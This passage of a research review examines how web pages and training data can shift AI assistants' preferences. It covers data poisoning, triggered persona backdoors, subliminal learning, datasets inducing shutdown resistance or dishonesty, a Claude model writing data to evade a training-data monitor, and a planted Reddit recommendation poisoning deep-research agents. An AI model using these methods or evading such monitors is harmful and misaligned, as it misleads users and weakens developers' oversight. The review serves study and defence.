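Their broader finding, that the number of planted documents matters more than their share, may still apply to preferences. Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter. At the 0.01% rate, the 65-million-parameter model therefore processed about 260,000 planted tokens, or about 5,000 short texts, and shifted by 9.5 points. The 709-million-parameter model processed about 284,000 at the 0.001% rate and shifted by 11.1. The two models processed similar amounts of planted text and shifted by similar amounts, although the planted share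 was ten times smaller in the larger model's training data.

Other pairs of models match less well, and all these figures are from before fine-tuning. The figures also show no threshold, since about 500 planted texts shifted the smallest model by 3 points and ten times as many shifted it by 9.5. Zhang and colleagues didn't establish a threshold for planted preferences either, because the only trigger they tested at a rate of 0.001% was one that makes the model produce gibberish.

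### The missing experiment

To find out whether bare mentions work, a researcher would have to compare them directly with claims. She could invent a few dozen helmet brands and plant claims about some of them, such as "Tarnwick makes safer helmets than Osterby". For others, she would plant sentences that put the name just as close to "safer", "helmets" and "Osterby", and just as often, without asserting anything about quality. The remaining names would appear equally often in text about something else, to show how much familiarity alone contributes. She would then pretrain models on equal amounts of each kind of text and ask them to recommend safe helmets before and after fine-tuning.

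No published study appears to have done this. The Andoria experiment by Zhang and colleagues had no group of bare mentions.

Nadkarni and colleagues came closer with an experiment on gender bias. They took two partly trained models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, that associated some professions more with "he" and others more with "she". In the next batch of training documents, they looked for those professions and swapped the pronouns to go against the stereotype. A pronoun had to be in the same document as the profession, but it did not have to refer to the person in that profession. After training on the edited documents, both models showed less bias.

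This is good evidence that changing which words occur together can change an association that isn't a fact. But some of the swapped pronouns must have referred to the person in the profession. Changing "the nurse finished her shift" to "his shift" changes the nurse's stated gender, so the edits changed claims as well as co-occurrences.

The same researchers also removed documents in which the two names in a fact appeared together, just before the models would have learned that fact. Accuracy fell, but stayed 31 to 67 points above what a model could get by always giving the most common answer. It fell to that level only when they removed every document that mentioned either name. Documents that mention just one of the names therefore seem to matter too, although the second removal took out far more text, between 17% and 44% of the documents.

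*Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) describes retraining a model on data with altered co-occurrence statistics as the classic way to show that those statistics affect its predictions. It estimates the effects for 32 models without retraining them, and concludes that they do rely on co-occurrence when they predict facts.

Retraining small models is now practical. *LMEnt* (2025) provides a Wikipedia-based training set in which every mention of a person, place or other entity is marked, and 12 models of up to 1 billion parameters trained on it. Its first results indicate that both co-occurrence and the form of a mention affect what the models learn. A researcher could add invented brands to such a set and control every mention of them. Graf and colleagues' largest model took about nine hours to train on four machines, so a university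 laboratory could easily run the comparison between mentions and claims.

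## Training experiments with data that pass inspection item by item

A company that publishes only true statements can still convey a message that no single statement contains, by choosing which ones to publish. To test whether models pick up such messages, several research groups trained models on sets of examples, none of which looks false or harmful on its own, and checked whether the set as a whole had changed the model.

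Nearly all of these experiments use fine-tuning, so the model trains on the planted examples with little other text in between, often several times. Web pages in pretraining data are instead scattered among other text.

### Working out a city from its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about cities with made-up labels. Each statement gave the distance or direction between one of these cities and a known city, such as "City 50337" being 16,900 km from Sydney. City 50337 was Paris, and the other labels stood for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that no nearby city would reveal the answer. They also added random errors to the distances so that the model couldn't match them with figures it had memorised.

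They then asked the model which country City 50337 is in and what people eat there. It consistently gave the right answers for City 50337 more often than it gave those same answers for the other labels. Co-occurrence can't easily explain this, because a model relying on it would have named one of the distant cities that appeared beside the label. The model seems to have inferred that City 50337 is Paris from thousands of measurements that don't include that fact.

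When the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in GPT-3.5's prompt instead, it essentially failed to identify the cities. They didn't let it write out its reasoning. Current assistants routinely do this, so the result is weak evidence about what they could infer from retrieved pages.

The training data was very different from ordinary web text. It consisted entirely of 5,045 examples for each place, all in much the same form and consistent with a single answer. Even so, the models performed unreliably across the study's five tasks. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them, so newer models may need fewer clues.

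### Harmless details about one man

Betley and colleagues (December 2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, fine-tuned a model on biographical details that match Adolf Hitler. Each detail, such as a taste for a certain composer, is harmless by itself and fits many people. Training on them together led the model to adopt his persona and behave badly in ways the details didn't mention.

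*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 90 examples were needed to make a model adopt a persona. In one version of the experiment, Betley and colleagues added a trigger to the 90 examples and mixed them with 3,000 ordinary answers that the model had written itself. The model then adopted the persona only when the trigger was present. Without the ordinary answers, the persona appeared in other conversations too.

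This resembles the inference about Paris, but co-occurrence could explain more of it. City 50337 had no associations from pretraining, whereas biographies mention these details near Hitler's name, so they probably appeared together many times in the pretraining data. Training on some of them could strengthen everything else the model associates with him.

In another experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with outdated names from an 1838 book. The model then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, even on subjects unrelated to birds. This may be because one general shift towards 19th-century language makes all 208 old names more likely at once, whereas learning them separately takes 208 smaller changes. The effect was much weaker in open models.

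*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists other side effects from the same paper, including a pro-Israel slant. This is closer than a persona to what a paying client might want. But this kind of fine-tuning uses answers that the assistant is supposed to give, so it directly teaches the assistant how to behave, while an article about Tarnwick only describes a company. These results therefore don't show that 90 such articles would change how an assistant describes Tarnwick.

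The details can also be in the prompt instead of the training data. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) cites work in which models adopted a persona when researchers put biographical facts in the prompt, especially for figures such as Hitler or Genghis Khan. Retrieved pages also enter the prompt, though they rarely read like a description of the assistant.

### From true details to an untrue conclusion

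A little arithmetic shows how true details can add up to a claim that nobody has made. Suppose that Tarnwick publishes ten facts about itself: a brain surgeon sits on its board, two of its engineers used to work for Osterby, its office is next door to a crash laboratory, and so on. Suppose also that each fact is twice as common among makers with an excellent safety record as among the rest. For a reader who treats the facts as independent, the odds that Tarnwick has such a record become

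new odds = old odds × 2 × 2 × … × 2 = old odds × 2¹⁰ = old odds × 1,024

The ten sentences therefore turn odds of 1 to 1,000 into slightly better than even, though none of them more than doubles the odds. A fact-checker who tests them will mark them all true.

The conclusion is unsound because Tarnwick chose the facts. Any company can find ten flattering things to report, and a careful reader would allow for that. A model learns to allow for it only where this helps it predict text. Nobody has shown that models weigh facts about brands in this way, and the numbers here are invented.

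However, there is good evidence that models trained on pairings infer propositions that the training text never states. Some of the models Huang and colleagues tested did this with the arbitrary link between countries and programming languages. The researchers also tried links that contradict common knowledge, such as pairing Paris with Japanese. Gemma-2-9B still placed the expected language at an average rank of 0.19, where 0 means it always came first. Qwen-2-7B averaged 4.55 and mostly failed to make the connection.

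To find out why this happens, Huang and colleagues analysed a single-layer transformer that multiplies two tables of numbers as part of its calculation. When training adjusted the two tables separately, the model extended the pattern to new people. When the researchers merged them into one table, the model learned the training examples but did not extend the pattern.

According to the proof, the difference arises because training with separate tables tends towards the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, a quantity that is low when a few shared patterns account for the whole table. A rule such as "people in this country use this language" covers a whole group with one pattern, so training favours it over a list of separate facts. Whether the model extends the rule depends on the share of people for whom the text gives both facts, not on whether the facts are related, so the same process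 produces both sound and false conclusions.

### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a preference from data that has no apparent connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything besides numbers. Then they fine-tune another model, the student, on the remaining lists and ask for its favourite animal. The student may answer "cat", although the word never appeared in its training data.

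Cloud and colleagues found that this largely required the teacher and student to share a base model, that is, to start from the same pretrained weights. They also proved that, under certain conditions, training on a teacher's output moves a student with the same starting point towards the teacher. Plausibly, the same internal features affect both the teacher's choice of numbers and its preference for cats. A student with those features would learn to copy the numbers by adjusting them, which would also change its answers about animals.

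Later work has relaxed the condition, but the effect is still not strong. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of students from small open models, varying what each shared with its teacher. They counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did. The table shows how often this happened with Pythia models and the typical gain among those students.

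| What differed between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 35.3 |
| Order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Starting numbers before pretraining | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both of these | 19% | 0.8 |
| Model size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Larger models show a similar gap. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a Qwen student and a Llama student trained on the same million lists of numbers, generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, and the Llama student did so in a few percent.

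Even within one model family, the effect may be fragile. Nief and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The preference transferred best with an add-on of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also generally disappeared when the test prompt lacked the opening instruction used in training. Tang and colleagues did produce the effect while training a whole model, though a much smaller one, so the dispute remains open.

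Tang and colleagues also found that a student can learn something from number frequencies alone. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only how often it used each number. Between 40% and 92% of the effect remained in three Pythia models, and between 5% and 36% in four OLMo models. The student learns from these frequencies only if its internal features link the numbers to the animal in roughly the way the teacher's do.

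Preferences transfer from one model family to another more easily through ordinary language than through numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two studies that achieved such transfer with text filtered to remove references to the preference. One of the methods doesn't require new text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers had 740,000 existing pairs of better and worse answers and used a small model to select 25,000 that would make other models sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with the user. Training on these pairs made several different models more sycophantic than training on a random selection did.

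That is selected truth on a large scale, since nobody altered the answers. But the researchers chose what the models trained on, while a publisher can choose only what to put on the web, and the developer then decides which of it to use.

### Data that looks ordinary to reviewers

Anthropic has had this problem with its own data. According to Ye and colleagues, it was discovered after the release of Claude Opus 4.7 that a set of business-skill examples used in training had made the model more dishonest.

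Ye and colleagues built 6,575 small data sets to study such cases. Most had about 150 questions and answers. Each set made a small model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, acting distressed or favouring academia. An AI model judged many of the sets to be as natural as real training data.

Ye and colleagues then showed machine-learning researchers samples of the data and asked which behaviour each set would cause. In 63% of trials, the researchers named a behaviour that the set did cause. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because most sets caused several of the behaviours. A version of GPT-5.6 scored 86%, partly because it often chose a side effect that most of the sets shared.

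When Ye and colleagues trained five other models on the sets, 72% of the sets had the same effect on all five, but only 53% did among the sets whose effects AI reviewers had found hardest to predict. The effects were often modest, and some didn't return when the researchers repeated the training. To use this method, a brand would have to train models repeatedly to find text that works. It also couldn't be sure that an effect found with 150 concentrated examples would carry over to pretraining, which Ye and colleagues didn't test.

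Anthropic has also attacked one of its own monitors, which was similar to the ones it uses on real training data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed a Claude model to write fine-tuning data that would pass the monitor and make a small research model misaligned, meaning inclined to behave in ways its developers don't want. Claude produced such data when given enough attempts.

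The researchers deliberately gave Claude an advantage by letting it practise against the monitor, which outsiders normally can't do. The monitor is also only one of Anthropic's defences. The experiment concerned harmful behaviour, which the monitor was meant to catch. A mild preference for one helmet maker would give such a monitor much less to detect.

### When clean data strengthens a planted effect

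Clarke and colleagues found cases where the ordinary text around planted text strengthened its effect, so developers can't count on ordinary text to dilute any planted text that gets through.

In one experiment, researchers told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same teacher had written for other users without the German instruction. With these added, the student answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training for just as long on only the original 5,000 lists had no such effect.

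The old bird names gave a similar result without a teacher model. The researchers put "Michael" before 600 requests answered with an obsolete name, and "Alice" or "James" before requests answered with a name still in use. Trained on only the 600 obsolete names, Qwen3-8B took on a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 current names raised this to 71.9%, and the model rarely took on the persona for other users.

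Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of attribution. If every example is both a request for a bird and a message from Michael, either one could account for the old-fashioned answer. Bird requests from Alice that receive modern answers rule out the request as the explanation, which leaves Michael's name. The researchers compare this to Rescorla and Wagner's theory of animal conditioning. When two cues always appear together, a strong link between one cue and the outcome limits the other cue's link to it. Presenting the first cue without the outcome allows the second cue's link to strengthen.

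They also give a simple formula for the share L of the trait that the student shows when a prompt contains the name:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p is the number of planted examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples match the planted ones. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to change. The constant a acts like that many extra examples showing the task without the trait, and c like that many extra examples showing the name without the trait.

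With 5,000 planted examples and the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 3% without clean data and about 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. Unrelated data has a q of 0, so no amount of it changes L. Consistent with this, the effect did not appear when general instruction data replaced all the clean number lists. The formula doesn't explain every result, since one model learned the German habit from 50,000 planted lists without any clean data.

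The most relevant finding for associative seeding is that the model associated the trait with a name. Suppose articles about Tarnwick are enthusiastic and similar articles about Osterby and other helmet makers are neutral. The neutral articles would help a model link the enthusiasm with Tarnwick rather than with helmet articles in general. Tarnwick wouldn't have to write the neutral ones, because the web already has plenty.

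But Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned small models for several passes through the data, and Qwen needed about 500 planted lists however much clean data they added. Once the average training batch contained fewer than one planted example, adding clean data weakened the effect again. A new brand's pages could easily be that rare in pretraining. Graf and colleagues did shift preferences with planted text that made up 0.001% of pretraining data, but they didn't vary the amount of contrasting text.

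### What an outside publisher could use

Co-occurrence requires the least from a publisher, because any page that mentions Tarnwick near "safety" adds to the count, regardless of who wrote the page or which model later trains on it.

A publisher can also make use of a model's ability to infer from evidence, and selected truths suit this particularly well. Tarnwick would need many accurate details that support the same conclusion and few pages that support a different one, which is easier for a new company than for Osterby. It is doubtful whether this would work at a publisher's scale. GPT-3.5 was trained on thousands of uniform clues to each city, and the model that took on Hitler's persona had already learned a great deal about him. No experiment here shows a model inferring something about an unfamiliar name from a few hundred varied web pages.

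Hidden signals like those in the number lists are much less practical. They work best when the publisher has a close relative of the target model and the developer fine-tunes on that relative's output. Their advantage is that the text never mentions the preference, which doesn't help Tarnwick because it wants people to see its name. They would be more useful to someone trying to get past a filter that looks for the name. GEO firms could also pass on such signals by accident, because they write pages with language models told to favour a client. Nobody appears to have measured whether this happens.

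## Experiments on the pages that AI search reads

Retrieval is easier to study than training because researchers can change a web page and look for the effect on an AI search system's answers within days. Some researchers hide instructions to the model in the page, but those experiments, like the "Summarize with AI" links, have little bearing on associative seeding.

### From a published page to an answer

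The system first decides whether to search, since it can also answer from what the model learned in training. If it searches, it retrieves candidate pages, ranks them, and gives the model only the top few. The model then writes an answer. It may cite a given page, use something from the page without citing it (researchers call this absorption), or ignore it.

Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, reviews 45 studies from the field's first two and a half years and writes the chance of a citation as a product:

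Pr(cited) = Pr(search) × Pr(retrieved given search) × Pr(cited given retrieved)

Suppose an assistant searches the web for 60% of questions about helmets, retrieves Tarnwick's page in 10% of those searches, and cites the page in half of those cases. It then cites the page in 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 3% of its answers. If perfect wording made the assistant cite the page every time it retrieved it, this would rise only to 6%. Getting the page retrieved four times as often, with the original wording, would raise it to 12%.

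ChatGPT may answer without searching. Martinez cites work by Schulte and colleagues in which it did so in 57.8% of runs, though they used a small set of Swiss questions. Whether a search finds a page can also depend on the model's training. Mohanadasan's conversations suggest that ChatGPT may start by searching for a brand it already knows. If that brand is Osterby, the search is unlikely to find a page about Tarnwick.

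Most experiments give the model a page and check how the model uses it, which measures only the last factor. Martinez considers there to be strong evidence that changing such a page can change the answer. But none of the 45 studies shows a technique that lastingly improves a page's chance of being found across several AI search products.

### Where the 40% claim comes from

Aggarwal and colleagues coined the term GEO in a 2024 paper. As Martinez describes it, they collected 10,000 questions, took the top five Google results for each, and had GPT-3.5 write an answer from those five pages. They then rewrote one of the pages in nine ways. They scored each page by the share of the answer's words attributed to it, giving less weight to later words. The five scores add up to 100, so the average score is 20.

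| Change to the page | Position-adjusted share | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | |
| Added keywords | 17.7 | −8% |
| Added references to sources | 24.6 | +27% |
| More fluent wording | 24.7 | +28% |
| Added statistics | 25.2 | +31% |
| Added quotations | 27.2 | +41% |

The rise from 19.3 to 27.2 is the main basis for the marketing claim that GEO increases visibility by "up to 40%". It amounts to about eight percentage points of one answer, for a page the model already had. Aggarwal and colleagues didn't test whether a search would find the rewritten page or whether anyone would click on it. They also tried 200 examples on Perplexity, where the largest gain on this measure was 22%. However, they uploaded the texts as files, so Perplexity didn't have to find them either.

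Because the shares add up to 100, a page can gain share only if other pages lose it. With added references, the fifth-place page's share rose by 115%, while the first-place page's fell by 30%. That effect would help a newcomer like Tarnwick.

Some rewrites added statistics or quotations, which are checkable claims, though the researchers did not strictly require them to be true. Making the wording more fluent need not add any claims, yet it raised the page's share by 28%. This is good evidence that a change that adds no checkable claims can affect an answer, once the model has the page. Adding keywords lowered the share, even though it is closer to a bare mention, since it puts more of the topic's vocabulary on the page without asserting anything.

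However, the score measures how much of the answer draws on a page, not whom the answer favours. Tarnwick's website could supply a third of an answer that recommends Osterby.

### Why the gains often disappear

Later experiments mostly failed to reproduce such gains. C-SEO Bench, by Puerto and colleagues (2025), tested rewriting methods on about 1,900 questions and 16,360 documents in six subject areas. Only three of the 54 combinations of method and subject area produced a significant improvement, according to Martinez, and with that many tests one or two could easily be due to chance. None of the three involved answering questions. Moving a page higher in the list given to the model helped more than most rewrites. The gains shrank as more pages adopted the same methods.

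Vishwakarma and colleagues (2026) ran 252,000 trials on six models, varying 18 features of the documents. Whether a model cited a document first depended mainly on the document's relevance to the question and its position in the list. Stating a price or a recent date also helped, while formatting made little difference. Each trial gave the model only two documents, so these results may not hold when a model reads a dozen pages.

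Relevance can outweigh signs of credibility. In a 2024 experiment with a test called ConflictingQA, Wan and colleagues gave models conflicting web pages and altered the pages to see which changes made a model adopt a page's answer. The models strongly favoured pages that explicitly addressed the question, often over pages with scientific references or a neutral tone. Martinez warns against concluding that credibility has no effect on models, but its effect is apparently smaller than a careful reader would expect.

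This helps anyone who publishes opinions. Suppose a buyer asks for the safest helmet for commuting. A page that is titled "The safest helmet for commuting" and praises Tarnwick for a few paragraphs matches the question almost word for word. Osterby's page of impact-test results, with references, may match it much less closely. Tarnwick could also match a question by selecting a true fact, but only if it has a flattering one on that exact point, whereas it can write an opinion to fit any question.

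Rewriting a page to suit the model that reads it can reduce citations if the changes make the page harder to retrieve. Kim and colleagues (2026) built SAGEO Arena, a test with 171,003 documents and 2,700 questions in which pages have to get through retrieval and ranking before a model reads them. When they rewrote only the body text of pages, the pages appeared among the top 20 search results about 9% less often. After a second round of ranking, they appeared in the top ten 16% less often, and final citations fell by 6%. If a rewrite makes a model 20% more likely to cite a page it has retrieved, but makes retrieval 25% less likely, the page is 10% less likely to be cited overall (1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9). An agency that tests its work by pasting the page into a chat window would see only the improvement, because that test skips retrieval.

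### One product, six descriptions

In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) used live pages and current AI search products. They invented 80 brands and gave each six products with identical specifications, apart from tiny price differences in some runs. One product had a plain description generated from a template, and different GEO methods rewrote the descriptions of the other five. Each product also had seven invented reviews, which the methods rewrote too. They put everything on a public website and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to rank each brand's six products.

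The products were essentially the same, so a consistent preference for one method's products must come from how the pages present them. A method called CORE, which repeatedly revises text in response to a model's rankings, took first place for 76.3% of brands on ChatGPT, 67.5% on Grok and 66.3% on Gemini, compared with the 16.7% expected from random choice.

Kong and colleagues then used a program to compare the numbers in each description with the product's specifications. It flagged only one of CORE's 80 descriptions, but all 80 from the method that adds statistics, which invented figures such as an 18% improvement in heat retention. When the researchers moved flagged products to the bottom of ChatGPT's rankings, CORE's rate of first-place rankings rose slightly, from 82.5% to 86.3% in the version with equal prices, so its advantage didn't depend on invented numbers.

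Of the experiments with live pages, this one comes closest to testing persuasive text without checkable falsehoods. It still falls short, because the program ignored claims without numbers and didn't check the reviews. Even the reviews with only vague praise were false, since they described products that don't exist.

The main version of the experiment also tests only the last step of the chain, because the researchers gave the assistant the addresses of all six pages and told it to use nothing else. When they gave ChatGPT only the brand's main page and left it to open the product pages itself, CORE's rate fell from 82.5% to 53.8%. CORE had an unfair advantage too, because the researchers had tuned its texts partly on ChatGPT's rankings.

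Position also mattered here. On ChatGPT, CORE won for 73.8% of brands when its page came last in the list and 93.8% when it came first. Gemini's results were erratic, with CORE winning 82.5% of the time when the pages were in random order but less than 30% in each of two fixed orders. Claude, which received the texts directly instead of visiting the website, ranked CORE last on average and most often chose the plain template description. A company that tunes its pages for one assistant may make another less likely to choose them.

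### One comment on Reddit

Tarnwick doesn't need its own page to rank well if it can add a sentence to a page that already does. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov at Cornell Tech tested this in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026). A deep-research agent is an AI system that runs many searches for one question and writes a long report with citations. The researchers found that such agents keep returning to the same few pages written by ordinary users. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing products.

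The researchers considered it unethical to plant text on the live web, so they wrote a program that intercepts an agent's search results. When the results included a chosen page, typically a Reddit thread, the program added about 13 words to the snippet, the short extract that a search engine shows. One addition recommended a restaurant that doesn't exist: "For the best Mexican food near Austin, choose Sol Azteca for authentic cuisine." The agent then reported that Sol Azteca came highly recommended and cited the Reddit thread.

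The results can be broken down as in Martinez's product. An open-source agent called Co-STORM retrieved the altered snippet in 60.6% of runs and named the planted business in 50.6% of those, or 30.7% of all runs. The three agents tested named the business in 38% to 51% of the runs in which they retrieved the snippet. This range is the one to compare with other tests of what a model does with a page it already has, but it doesn't measure the share of all users who would see the planted name.

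The 13 planted words were added to a 25-word snippet and made up about a third of the result, so they were hard for the agent to miss. But planted text also worked when agents received whole Reddit threads, where it was at most 4% of the text. Agents named the planted business in 30% to 53% of the runs in which they retrieved the thread.

Results varied widely by topic. Agents that retrieved a planted tip about an alternative to the American Automobile Association's roadside assistance passed it on in at least two-thirds of cases. For a planted cryptocurrency, the rate was between 0% and 30%. The researchers suggest that greater scepticism about unknown coins may explain the lower rate. When the planted text was only about eight words long, the agents usually cited the altered page but named the business in only 15% to 43% of cases. One sentence of about 20 words was enough for the full effect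 in two of the three agents.

Harold Triedman's explanation, in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, is that models often treat a text's similarity to the question as a sign that the text is accurate. This agrees well with Wan and colleagues' finding about relevance.

The sentence about Sol Azteca is a recommendation, and a fact-checker could refute only the claim that the restaurant exists. If a real restaurant near Austin had posted the same sentence about itself, there would be nothing to refute. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about opinions than experiments that plant invented facts. However, a longer planted text, for an imaginary dating app, stated that the app "consistently emerges as the top choice" in searches, which someone could check.

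It's less clear how well the method would work on commercial products. All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model. For commercial agents, Zhang and colleagues could only examine which pages they cite. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% (3 of 748) in OpenAI's Deep Research. The simulation also didn't test whether moderators would have left the comment up. A Reddit spokesperson told 404 Media that the company has sophisticated systems against inauthentic content and that such campaigns can backfire when users notice them.

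### A concept that nobody had heard of

For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University published articles on live sites. They first recorded which websites ten AI search products cite, and then posted 27 articles on nine publishing platforms that these products favour. The articles covered an invented engineering concept called the Cactus Gravity Protocol, an invented keyboard, and whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. The researchers asked all ten products about each topic every day for a week.

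They counted how many answers cited one of their articles and how many repeated a planted detail, such as a made-up report number. The percentages below cover only products that cited an article at least once, starting from the day of each product's first citation.

| Topic | Products that cited an article | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
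| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

Over the whole week and all ten products, 17.5% of answers cited an article.

Southern (2026) noted in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, a report for the trade site Search Engine Journal, that the other topics mostly failed. That is right for these three topics, but Liu and colleagues also tried ten more invented subjects, including a snack shop, a toy and a bookstore. For nine of them, at least three products cited the posts. So the failures don't show that the method works only for strange engineering concepts.

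Competition from other pages is a likelier explanation. If nobody else has written about the Cactus Gravity Protocol, a search for it has little else to return. Such a gap is usually called a *data void*, and *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) describes how someone could create one on purpose by inventing a term, publishing a definition, and getting people to ask an assistant about it. Thousands of pages already discuss helmet safety, so Tarnwick's situation is more like that of the articles about junior programmers. Liu and colleagues suspect that existing coverage weakened the effect of those articles, but point out that their topics differed in other ways too.

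Even the opinion articles contained a false claim, citing a nonexistent report for the figure that AI completes 91.3% of the tasks once given to junior developers. The researchers needed such details to prove that an answer drew on their articles, so they measured the spread of false details rather than opinions. An assistant could have read the articles, left out the figure, and become slightly more confident that AI will replace junior programmers. The experiment would have missed this change, which is the kind that associative seeding aims to produce.

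Some of the team's other findings don't depend on whether the text is false. In all five comparisons of matched articles, those on sites that AI search often cites showed up first. On the most successful of the rarely cited sites, it took 20 posts to get any response, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog got no citation within a week. More posts also helped on Sohu, a Chinese portal that AI search often cites, but citations rose far less than proportionally. An invented topic with one article there received 24 citations, and another with 20 articles received 128.

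The researchers deleted all 27 articles after 11 days, but some products still cited them on day 15, probably from stored copies. Someone who persuades a website to take down a misleading page may therefore have to wait before the answers change.

Finally, the team paid a GEO firm $14 to promote an invented research topic. The firm published 13 posts within half an hour, and an hour later the Chinese assistant Doubao cited one of them and repeated its made-up details. One purchase can't establish how often such services work, but *GEOHunter* (2026) shows that commercial placement also happens on a large scale.

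### A paperweight company without a history

Ahrefs, the search-marketing company behind the statistics on brand mentions, ran a similar test in 2025 with a fictional maker of luxury paperweights called Xarumei. According to PPC Land, Ahrefs put up a website for Xarumei and asked eight AI products 56 questions about the firm. It then published a page of official answers on the site and planted three conflicting stories elsewhere, in a blog post, a Reddit question-and-answer session, and a Medium article.

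Gemini at first answered that Xarumei might not exist. After the new pages appeared, it repeated as fact the Medium article's story of a founder named Jennifer Lawson and nine employees in Portland. Before telling that story, the article debunked some of the claims in the other two fakes, which may have made it more convincing. The two ChatGPT models did better, citing the official answers in 84% of their responses. Claude kept answering that the brand didn't exist, but it never read the website.

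Ahrefs concluded that the most detailed story wins in AI search, even when it is false. Roger Montti disputed this in Search Engine Journal, arguing that when a company has no history, reviews or links from other sites, there is no truth to compare the lies with. He also found that 49 of the 56 questions assumed things that no source had established. One, for example, was about the defect rate of Xarumei's glass paperweights. The official page's answer to many such questions was "we do not disclose", while the fake pages gave names and numbers. The systems may simply have favored pages that contained an answer.

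Montti is right that this was a poor test of whether AI search favors lies over truth. But several systems repeated planted claims that the official page explicitly denied, and a company's denial is evidence about that company even if the company is new.

The planted text consisted of false claims, so the test shows only that text on web pages can influence the answers. But if AI search systems favour pages that answer the question, true answers should benefit too. If a buyer asks whether Tarnwick has ever recalled a helmet, the assistant will find a clear "no" on Tarnwick's website and has no obvious reason to add that the company is eight months old.

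Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, published an invented list of the tech journalists who are best at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. According to Search Engine Journal, Google's AI products and ChatGPT repeated it within 24 hours, but Claude did not. His list probably had no competition from other pages on the subject.

Questions about Xarumei also named the company, which makes retrieval much easier. Martinez describes a study of 112 startups by Sharma (2026). ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of their products when the question named them, but mentioned them in only 3.32% of answers to general questions about what to buy. For Perplexity, the figures were 94.3% and 8.29%. An experiment that asks about an invented brand by name can therefore succeed easily without showing that the brand would come up when someone asks which paperweight to buy.

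### Pages that only mention a name

None of these experiments planted a bare mention of a name. Mentions can add up across thousands of pages in training, but in retrieval, a passing reference to Tarnwick can affect an answer only if it is on one of the few pages the system fetches for that question.

A mention might still help if the system fetches the page. The guide that covers "Osterby, Tarnwick and four other makers" gives an assistant six names to offer a buyer who asks what to consider, but no reason to put Tarnwick first. Mohanadasan's conversations suggest that assistants seldom repeat such names, since ChatGPT's answers included few of the brands that appeared only on the retrieved pages. But he didn't separate pages that recommended a brand from pages that only named it.

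The Cornell program could make that separation with one more set of runs, in which the 13 added words name Sol Azteca among other restaurants near Austin and recommend none of them.

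## Measurements of deployed assistants

In the retrieval experiments, researchers wrote the planted text themselves. Marketing firms and governments have been publishing such text for years, so researchers can also look for it in assistants' answers to ordinary questions. These measurements are more realistic than experiments but harder to interpret, because nobody knows what the assistant would have answered without the text.

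### A network traced from two purchased articles

The largest study of a commercial operation is *GEOHunter*, by researchers at UCLA and Georgia Tech. They invented a company and paid a Chinese GEO vendor to publish two articles promoting it. The articles appeared on the video platform Bilibili and on 360kuai, the search company Qihoo 360's content platform.

The accounts that published them also promoted other companies. A placement has to name its client, so the researchers took client names from the accounts' titles, searched the platforms for those names, and looked at who else had written about them. They added an account to the network if it showed at least one of these signs of coordination:

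- it promoted two or more clients;
- it used the same or nearly the same title as another account promoting the same client;
- it posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

They then searched for the new accounts' clients, and so on. They ran the same search on Baijiahao, a publishing platform owned by the search company Baidu.

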